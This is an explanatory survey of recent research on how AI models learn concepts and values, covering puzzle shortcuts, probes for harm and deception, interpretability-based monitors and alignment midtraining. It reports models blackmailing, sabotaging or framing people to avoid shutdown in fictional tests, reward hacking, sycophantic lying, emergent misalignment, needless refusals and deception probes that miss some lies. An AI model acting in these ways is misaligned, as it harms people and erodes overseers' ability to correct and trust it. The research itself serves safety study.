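When the models received the grids as pictures, the pattern reversed, and they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. With code, o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles and stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini produced the right grid for 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The team found visual errors, such as a misjudged grid size or an object slightly out of place, in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's. A person with blurred vision might fail the same puzzles despite knowing the rule.

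Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. On these puzzles, o3's score overstated its competence when it worked with digits and understated it when it worked with pictures.

The comparison with people has some gaps. People saw pictures, while the models whose shortcuts drew attention saw digits. People given only digits might also notice that 4 comes between 1 and 7, but Beger and colleagues did not test this. They also had people's rules only for correct answers, because the original researchers had collected no others. Even if people did use shortcuts on digits, a high score on digits wouldn't be good evidence of the intended concepts, in people or in models.

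A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. The rule and the grid matched in over 90% of the cases the team examined, which makes the rules reasonable evidence but doesn't prove that the model used them. A model's rules can also vary between runs. When the team ran each model three times on 48 test grids, its three rules fell into the same group for only about 55% of the grids. The 27% figure is therefore better read as a tendency across many puzzles than as a list of concepts that o3 lacks. The team did not test newer models.

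### Images that make two classifiers disagree

ConceptARC's designers chose its puzzles to be easy for people, and researchers discovered its shortcuts only by reading the rules. They can instead search for inputs to which two models confidently give different answers, called controversial stimuli, and ask people which answer is right.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used this method on four image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. These attacks alter an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. Earlier studies had found that classifiers trained this way resemble biological vision in some respects, so there was reason to hope that they would also draw category boundaries where people do.

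To make an image, the researchers picked two classifiers and gave each a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. An image generator turned a list of 130 numbers into a picture, and a search program adjusted the numbers to minimize this quantity:

L = −log P₁(lion) − log P₂(race car)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to their own targets. L is about 0.21 if both are 0.9, but about 2.31 if one is 0.99 and the other is 0.1. The search therefore favors images that make both classifiers confident in different answers. The generator was trained on photographs, so its images contained object-like forms rather than meaningless patterns.

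Four classifiers form six pairs, and eight categories allow 56 ways to assign each pair two different targets. The team ran at least eight searches for each combination and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people then each viewed a share of the images and chose between the two target categories, with ten people judging each image.

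Searching for images on which two classifiers confidently disagree is a much stricter test than sampling images at random. If there is only one such image in a million, a random sample will probably miss it, but a search can move toward it step by step.

Each of the four classifiers was tested on images made to separate it from another classifier, and matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Ambiguous images don't explain the difference, because even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

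These numbers depend partly on how the team selected the images. The two classifiers always give opposite answers on these images, so exactly one of them matches whichever category a person chooses. Their scores must therefore add up to 100%, and the average over all four classifiers must be about 50%, however good they are.

A single classifier could still have done well. Reznik and colleagues simulated human answers from one classifier's preferences, with a realistic amount of disagreement between people, and that classifier matched the answers 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. None of the four real classifiers came close, so none has the same boundaries as people throughout the region searched. But four classifiers that each differed from people on only one image in a million might also have scored about 50%, because the search would have found those images. A score near chance therefore doesn't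 show how often a classifier goes wrong on ordinary photographs.

Reznik and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing 17 other attack-resistant classifiers, which had played no part in the search, on the same images. These matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. Pairs of the 17 classifiers agreed 67.2% of the time, so they didn't share an alternative concept of a lion or a race car. The classifiers that resisted attacks best matched people no more often than the rest. However, the images were unusual ones that other classifiers had disagreed about, and participants had to choose one of the two categories even if they saw neither.

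People may have blind spots of this kind too, but finding them would require a similar search aimed at one person, which is very difficult. The method also can't find a mistake that both models make. If two assistants had both learned to refuse requests with alarming words, a search for disagreements between them would never find the request about the frozen program.

### Easy questions and repeated tries

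Newer models make fewer mistakes on simple tasks, but they aren't fully consistent. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models in November on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question is how many of the front mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The variants change details such as the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Someone who can answer the mug question should also be able to answer its variants.

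The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent, at 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored about 80 percentage points lower when consistency was required instead of a single success.

How the questions were selected also affects these scores. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The questions are easy for people, but models would presumably score higher on a random sample of easy questions.

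Occasional mistakes explain part of the drop. If they are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The five best models also solved every family when one success in four tries was enough, which suggests that they can do what the questions require, but not reliably. A model that relied on a wrong rule would be more likely to fail the same question every time, as Claude's rule for the middle color would on a row such as yellow, blue, orange. People sometimes miscount mugs too, so an occasional mistake is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

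Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. On these questions, as on the ConceptARC grids, a model may therefore answer wrongly because it misreads the picture, not because it doesn't understand "steam" or "in front".

### Consistency from a single rule

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) also found that newer models are more consistent, though they tested choices about gambles rather than how models apply concepts. They offered models either a sure payment or an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure payment from 5 to 15 tokens to find the point at which each model switched from the gamble to the sure payment. They then repeated the test with 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences that shouldn't matter, such as a remark that a financial advisor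 would review the answer. They also changed the order of the options and the reply format.

The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved, but Claude Opus 5's moved by 0.95 tokens when the options changed places, and by 1.46 tokens when all the sure payments appeared together instead of one at a time. In a separate comparison of OpenAI models, those from the GPT-4 generation were generally less stable than their successors, and smaller models were less stable than larger ones.

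Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the improvement to newer models being more likely to calculate expected value, by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average however the question describes it, so a model that applies this general rule, rather than reacting to particular phrasings, will give the same answer each time.

However, users may not want models to follow this rule. In more realistic scenarios, many of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, still treated the choice as a calculation and responded surprisingly little to legal or moral constraints. This approach made them ignore irrelevant wording, and apparently also details that a person might consider decisive. Claude Opus 5, the least stable of the four when the wording changed, was more sensitive to what the decision was about.

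## Do models detect harm and falsehood, or words and phrasings that go with them?

Researchers can't always tell from a model's answers what rule produced them, so they also look for concepts in its internal activity. They usually use a probe, a small classifier like the one that recovered the board from Othello-GPT. If probes could reliably detect when a model represents a request as harmful or a statement as false, developers could monitor the model regardless of what it wrote.

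A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers, 8,192 of them in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. To train a probe for harm, researchers run the model on requests that people have labeled harmful or harmless, and record one of these lists for each request. They often choose the last token's list, because it can carry information about everything before it. A training procedure then looks for weights w and a constant b that make the score

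w · h + b

positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. Here h is the recorded list, and w · h is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its own weight. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists, so researchers speak of a "harm direction" or a "truth direction". The model itself doesn't change.

A probe also learns only from labels. With 800 labeled requests and 8,192 weights, some choice of weights will almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels were random. A good score on held-out requests rules out an arbitrary fit like that, but the probe may still have found a direction for some other feature that coincides with harm.

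### Flagging a bread recipe

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes for harmful requests on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets.

The team then tested the probes on datasets that weren't used to train them. The probes classified 79% to 95% of new harmless requests correctly, but only 0% to 43% of the requests in two new harmful datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Their accuracy on the harmful requests was 56 to 99 percentage points lower than on data like their training data. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model missed every request in HarmBench.

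So the probes classified most of the unfamiliar requests as harmless. Differences in form between the training datasets could explain this. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and one of the harmful datasets was called ForbiddenQuestions. A probe could separate the two fairly well by checking whether a request is a question, but it would then classify harmful instructions as harmless.

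Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier that only counted words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, on test data drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Vocabulary is therefore enough to tell these datasets apart, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it.

To find out, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased them, accuracy recovered. The table gives accuracy for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training data.

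| Model | Original requests | Harmless rewrites | Rephrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The drop shows that the probes depended heavily on phrasing. The recovery is weaker evidence, because probes like these tended to classify anything unfamiliar as harmless, and rephrasing makes a request less familiar. Rephrasing the harmful originals would have shown whether the probes could still detect them. Some of the rewrites may also have been odd, since GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

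The team also tested the probes on XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words. One of them, "How to kill a Python process", is almost the same as the question about the frozen program. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless requests.

Other types of classifier had the same problem, and so did probes on models without safety training. Probes on a model's first layer, where it has hardly begun to process the request, were 94% to 98% accurate on examples like those they were trained on, as one would expect if surface features were enough to classify the requests.

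### What a failed probe shows

A model may encode a stable notion of harm even if probes for harm fail badly on new data. Wang and colleagues assumed otherwise, but phrasing and harm coincided in the probes' training data, so a probe could use either, and its failure shows that it used phrasing. The model may have represented both, just as the Waterbirds networks still had features for birds that retraining on balanced images could recover. The equivalent for harm would be to train a probe on examples about bombs, bread and killed programs in every kind of phrasing, then test it on kinds of harm it hadn't encountered.

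When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The team concluded that the models can recognize harm but the probes don't use this ability. However, the four datasets didn't include the bread rewrites or XSTest, so the models might also have relied partly on alarming words.

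The team also plotted the models' internal activity, and harmful requests appeared close to their harmless rewrites. But such a plot shows only the directions in which activity varies most. A model could distinguish a request about bombs from one about bread along a direction in which activity varies much less.

### Harm without refusal, refusal without harm

Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* to ask whether safety training gives a model anything beyond a tendency to refuse.

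They compared the model's activity at the end of the user's request with its activity at the end of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting that the user doesn't see. According to a post of the same title, activity at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, and activity at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model would refuse. Some harmless requests that the model refused therefore clustered with other harmless requests at the end of the request, and with other refused requests at the end of the prompt.

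The team then subtracted the model's average activity for harmless requests from its average activity for harmful ones. When they added this difference, the harm direction, to the activity for a harmless request, the model refused. Adding a separate refusal direction also made it refuse, so the refusal didn't show that the first direction was about harm. To distinguish the two directions, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answered "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", though a direction that only made the model refuse should have favored "No". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer as "No".

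The change to "Certainly" is the more convincing result. "No" is also a common way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might have kept the answer at "No" regardless of how the model represented harm. Replying to a reader, the team acknowledged that this direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words, and wondered whether models have any concept of declining to answer. *HARC* (2026), a later study, also found separable directions for harm and refusal.

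Given these findings, an assistant that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program may still represent the request as harmless. Its refusals may depend on something else, so a needless refusal doesn't by itself show that the model has mistaken an alarming word for harm. The spurious correlation would then affect when the model refuses rather than its concept of harm. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier on the activity that tracked harm, and it was particularly good at recognizing needlessly refused requests as harmless.

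The models in this work, such as Llama 2 and Qwen2, are old, so the results don't show how often current assistants refuse harmless requests. A low refusal rate on XSTest would also be hard to interpret now, because the test dates from 2023 and developers can train models on similar requests. Such training might teach a model the intended concept, or it might only teach it exceptions for requests about programs and processes.

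### Fifty-five kinds of harm, one direction

Harm includes things as different as racial hatred and employment scams, and a model might represent each kind separately. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Shah, Angeline and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025). They trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the probes pointed in nearly the same direction. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the probes' weights.

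This could mean that the model has one general representation of harm, or the probes might have in common only the difference in style between the harmful and harmless datasets. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts, and its harmless examples came from a set of ten Alpaca prompts.

The words that activated the probes most strongly add to this suspicion. The weapons probe responded to "terrorism", but also to "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The data theft probe had the same top ten words, except with "hardware" in place of "terrorism". The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data but 65% off distribution, where the task was only to distinguish harmful requests from grade-school math problems.

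Pushing the model's activity away from the shared direction raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 89% to as much as 100%. The direction therefore has some connection with harmful responses, but this doesn't show that it represents what the 55 kinds of harm have in common.

### Truth and the word "not"

Researchers usually score probes for truth and deception by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie and a randomly chosen honest statement in the right order. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed.

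AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold a probe uses to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a probe scores every harmful request in a new dataset at −3 and every harmless one at −5. Its AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of zero it classifies every request as harmless. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some of their probes might still have ranked new harmful requests above harmless ones.

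A truth probe may fail on statements that contain "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they systematically mistook true statements for false ones and false statements for true ones. A probe would do this if it detected whether words belong together, because "Paris", "capital" and "France" still belong together in the false statement "Paris is not the capital of France". In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain statements also handled negated ones well. The probes' scores on plain statements did not reveal this difference between layers.

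A probe can also fail because of the model it is used on. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently between statements and their negations. A weaker model may have no consistent truth feature for even a better probe to find.

Successful transfer can also mislead. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to detect lies in a small Qwen model, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject scored a perfect 1.000 on the others. But the honest responses and the lies followed the same template in every subject, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have detected the template, which testing on another subject can't rule out.

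### Which lies do probes miss?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on Llama 3.3-70B, using true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one type transferred well to the others. Vocabulary alone does not easily explain this, because statements about triangles, boiling water and Frodo's ring share few words.

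The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. For the first, the team asked the model a science question, then asked again with a biography of the user and the user's preferred answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a sycophantic lie. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violated the instruction and counted as a lie.

Whether these are failures depends on which concept the test is meant to detect. A model that changes its answer because a self-described mathematician disagrees might be deferring to an expert, as Burge's patient does with the doctor. A true statement by someone told to lie is still true, so a probe for falsehood shouldn't flag it. Falsehood, dishonesty and disobedience often occur together, but these datasets separate them in ways that ordinary true and false sentences don't.

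Results for deception vary just as much. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a common method meant to capture the intention to deceive. Researchers give a model the same statement twice, once with instructions to pretend to be honest and once to pretend to be deceptive. They leave out the end of the statement, so the probe gets only "The blue whale is the", which is too little to show whether the statement is true.

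On ten datasets that were more realistic, this probe's average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 where the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than chance, on one dataset where the model lied under pressure about facts it could otherwise state correctly. The team also trained 2,000 variants of the probe. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in their performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

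The best single probe raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. But on nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. Either the model's activity clearly encodes each kind of deception, or each dataset has its own superficial cue that marks the deceptive examples, and these scores can't distinguish the two. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations choose probes for the kinds of deception that worry them most, which would produce a collection of specialized detectors.

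*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a similar pattern in October. Three of its five deception probes scored 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best overall score across two new datasets was 0.722. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on one of these datasets, where, as in the training data, honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers and differed only in the instructions. No probe scored above 0.706 on the other, a set of role-playing scenarios in which the answers themselves were deceptive. An earlier probe on the larger Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.964 on role-playing, so model size may matter too.

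### A general direction made of narrow ones

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their types of truth and lying together, it did well on all of them, including the two that the other probes had missed. They conclude that a general truth direction exists even though probes trained on one type don't find it. They also found directions that worked for one type and were near chance on the rest. On their account, the same model has both general and specific directions, and a probe usually picks up a mixture.

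However, a direction that works for every type could itself be a mixture. Suppose one direction in a model responds only to factual lies and another only to sycophantic ones:

| Statement | Direction A | Direction B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lie | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sycophantic lie | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe trained on both kinds of lie can use A + B to detect every lie of either kind, even though nothing in the model represents what the two kinds have in common. The combined direction would miss a third kind of lie that activated neither A nor B.

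Ying and colleagues raise this possibility based on an experiment that changed the activity of a smaller Llama model. Pushing the activity along the specific directions raised the odds the model gave to correct answers over wrong ones by about 5% on average, while pushing it along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The model may therefore have the general feature without using it to choose answers. However, the test used only factual questions, which may have favored the specific directions. Leaving one kind of lie out of the joint training would test more directly whether the direction is general. Ying and colleagues also warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new kinds of deception.

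Training after pretraining can also change how these representations relate to each other. Probes trained on statements of fact, logic, fiction and definition scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original Llama 70B model, but 0.62 in the version trained to be an assistant. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore work less well on the next.

### How far developers rely on these detectors

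Developers have become more interested in reading models' internal activity as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned to safety work with more immediate uses. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider those tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

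One way to translate a model's internal numbers into words uses no labels for harm or deception, so it can't exploit a correlation between those labels and phrasing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. But the training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the numbers, whether or not they are accurate, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

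Probes are also used on recent models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Goodfire, an interpretability company that sells probe-based monitors, found the direction using simple synthetic code examples. It reports that its probes transfer well beyond their training data in large open models and catch cases that a monitor of the models' written reasoning misses.

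To check whether the direction was a spurious correlation, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another was about a program that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image. Both texts are about gaming a measure and neither is code, so they are better evidence of a general concept than a high score on more code would be. But looking only at the texts with the strongest activation can't show how often the direction also activates when nobody is cheating.

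In December, the UK's AI Security Institute judged in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

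## Which values does a model pick up from examples of good behavior?

Developers convey many of an assistant's values through examples. After pretraining a model to continue all kinds of text, they fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant behaves the way they want. Each conversation works like a label, because it marks one response as right for one situation. It often doesn't show why the response is right, so a set of good examples can fit several values, just as one set of refusals fitted four rules about harm.

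### One cheese dataset, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) built a simple case of this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their examples expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability, like American things, or just like cream cheese.

The team trained two copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1-8B, each on a different collection of synthetic documents. In one collection, the cheese preferences came from a belief that good things should be affordable, and in the other they came from an attachment to American culture. The team then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred more affordable art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

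Copies trained on the documents and on general instructions, but not on conversations about cheese, showed the values less strongly. So the conversations about cheese strengthened a value that the model then applied to art or politics. The documents seem to have changed the model's inductive bias, so that examples compatible with both values moved each copy toward a different value.

Li and colleagues call this method model spec midtraining. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave, and midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

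Reasons can also clarify the labels people give. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both candidate replies ask for clarification. An annotator preferred the longer one because the shorter one seemed a little snarky in asking the user to rephrase the question in English. Without that reason, one could easily assume the annotator wanted more detail. A model trained only on such choices might learn to write longer answers instead of more considerate ones.

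### From conversations to conduct

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. In their test, a model handling a company's email learns that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The test differed greatly from the fine-tuning data, which consisted of short conversations with one question and one answer. The documents discussed why fear of being shut down can distort an agent's judgment, and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means.

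Training on both the documents and the examples reduced the average rate of harmful conduct from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. When the team trained the same models without the documents, on examples that included written reasoning, the rates fell only to 48% and 14%.

The documents were most useful when examples were scarce. With them, Qwen2.5-32B needed only about one-fortieth as many examples to reach a similar rate of harmful conduct. But as the number of examples with written reasoning grew toward 80,000, Qwen3-32B's harmful conduct fell close to zero even without the documents, so the test could no longer show a difference between the two methods. Enough well-reasoned examples may therefore work as well as an explanation, at least on this test.

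### Why Claude blackmailed people, and what stopped it

Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than training that accidentally encouraged the behavior. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model worked as an agent, using tools to act on its own. In situations the training examples didn't cover, the model apparently relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including in science fiction.

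Several results support this diagnosis. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was named Claude than when it had another name. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of misbehavior, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The rate also kept falling during later reinforcement learning, which would be odd if that training had caused the problem.

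The team then compared ways to fill the gap. The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Approximate size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the AI doesn't misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios in which it also discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
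| More scenarios of that kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The AI does nothing wrong in any of these examples. In the plain ones it often just does its task, while in the better ones it explains why, for example, sabotaging a rival system would be wrong. The team generated these better responses with added instructions about honesty and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because the results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 conversations.

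The most surprising examples are those in which the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, so the conversational format wasn't enough by itself.

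Training on test-like scenarios lowered misbehavior on the tests but not on separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such scenarios. One would expect this if Sonnet 4.5 had partly learned a narrow rule about one kind of scenario.

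Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories, reduced another model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Models trained this way still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, as did Opus 4.5. They could evidently describe Claude's values without fully treating them as their own.

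### When the explanation doesn't stick

Other researchers have had less success with documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 experiment that trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same amount about AIs that behave badly. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. But after further training in reasoning, they behaved similarly in most chats and in agentic tests, and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better on one benchmark.

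This suggests that the documents mainly made AI misconduct a more prominent topic for the model, without teaching it which side to take. However, the OpenAI researchers deliberately left out safety training. Li and colleagues had found that documents and examples together had a much larger effect than either alone, so the OpenAI experiment lacked one of the two parts the method seems to need.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, kept both training stages and varied the examples. Their models played clerks assigning trading crews to voyages in an invented world. A clerk could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that, among other things, gives priority to crews with less work so far that year. The team trained one model on documents about clerks who follow the charter and another on documents about clerks who maximize profit. Both models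 then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the cheapest crew was always the right choice under the charter. When the two criteria later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, much as in the cheese experiment.

The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

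This sensitivity is partly reasonable. The other 98% of examples fit both motives equally well, so only the 164 bear on the choice between them, and they all favor profit. A similar sensitivity helped in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels taught agents to value the coin. But a clerk who believed in the charter might treat 164 violations as other clerks' mistakes. If a few examples can override a value, developers have to keep nearly all their data free of such mistakes.

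Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules they knew only from documents. The examples in this experiment illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The gains shrank when the documents described AI clerks following those two clauses but gave no worked examples. A second experiment used the rules of a fictional programming language, and compliance with undemonstrated rules fell during fine-tuning.

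These rules are a hard test of understanding because some are arbitrary. One tie-breaker favors the crew that has deferred more voyages that quarter, which no one could deduce from the rest of the charter. The models therefore had to memorize such rules and apply them, whereas a model that understands why blackmail is wrong might work out why framing someone is wrong too. Most conditions also had only one training run, and Baines and colleagues expect that the leading developers have better methods.

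### Which values move together

Training a model to be honest might also make it less kind or more careful. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and fine-tuned separate copies of four open models on individual values. They then tested each copy in scenarios where two values conflicted.

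The score for a side effect is the share of the possible change that happened. Suppose a model acts on a value in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training on a different value raises this to 80%, the score is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, because the rate rose by half the amount it could have. If the rate falls to 30% instead, the score is (0.3 − 0.6)/0.6 = −0.5.

The best predictors of how training on one value affects others compared the model's internal activity when it applied each value in context. Their correlation with these side effects reached 0.45, compared with only 0.05 for the similarity of the values' descriptions, as measured by a standard text-comparison model. The highest correlation any measure of this kind could have achieved was about 0.89, so much remains unexplained.

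Developers write their specs as descriptions, so this is a warning that a model may group values differently from how the text does. The model's groups may still make sense to people, since a person who thought about how each value works in practice might predict the side effects better than a text-comparison model can. When Liu and colleagues sorted a larger set of values by one model's internal activity, they got four recognizable clusters: emotional support and healthy relationships, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and professional integrity. The pattern of similarities between values was also much the same in all the models they trained (an average correlation of 0.84). Like other evidence of convergence, this doesn't show that the models apply each value to exactly the same cases.

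Sets of similar values also seem to be more robust. The team trained 64 copies of one model on six values each, then inserted a reply that violated those values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models returned to their values more reliably when the six had similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43).

Some side effects are easier to predict. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports predicting, before any training, which behaviors a set of human preferences will strengthen or weaken, with an R² of 0.9. A developer could use such predictions to remove data that would teach the model an unwanted behavior.

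### A narrow lesson in bad behavior

The most striking evidence that models learn broad values from narrow examples comes from examples of bad behavior. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave dangerous medical advice or praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, which the team called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that such answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions and 6% of responses to 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

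The team also trained models on the same insecure code, but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. These models showed no broad misalignment on the original tests. The code was identical, so the difference must come from what the examples imply about the assistant. Someone who discovers that a contractor secretly sabotages clients' software would distrust the contractor's medical advice too, but wouldn't distrust a teacher's advice because the teacher prepares flawed code for students.

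Traits other than bad intentions can also spread beyond the training topic. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that used 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century when asked about other topics. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states.

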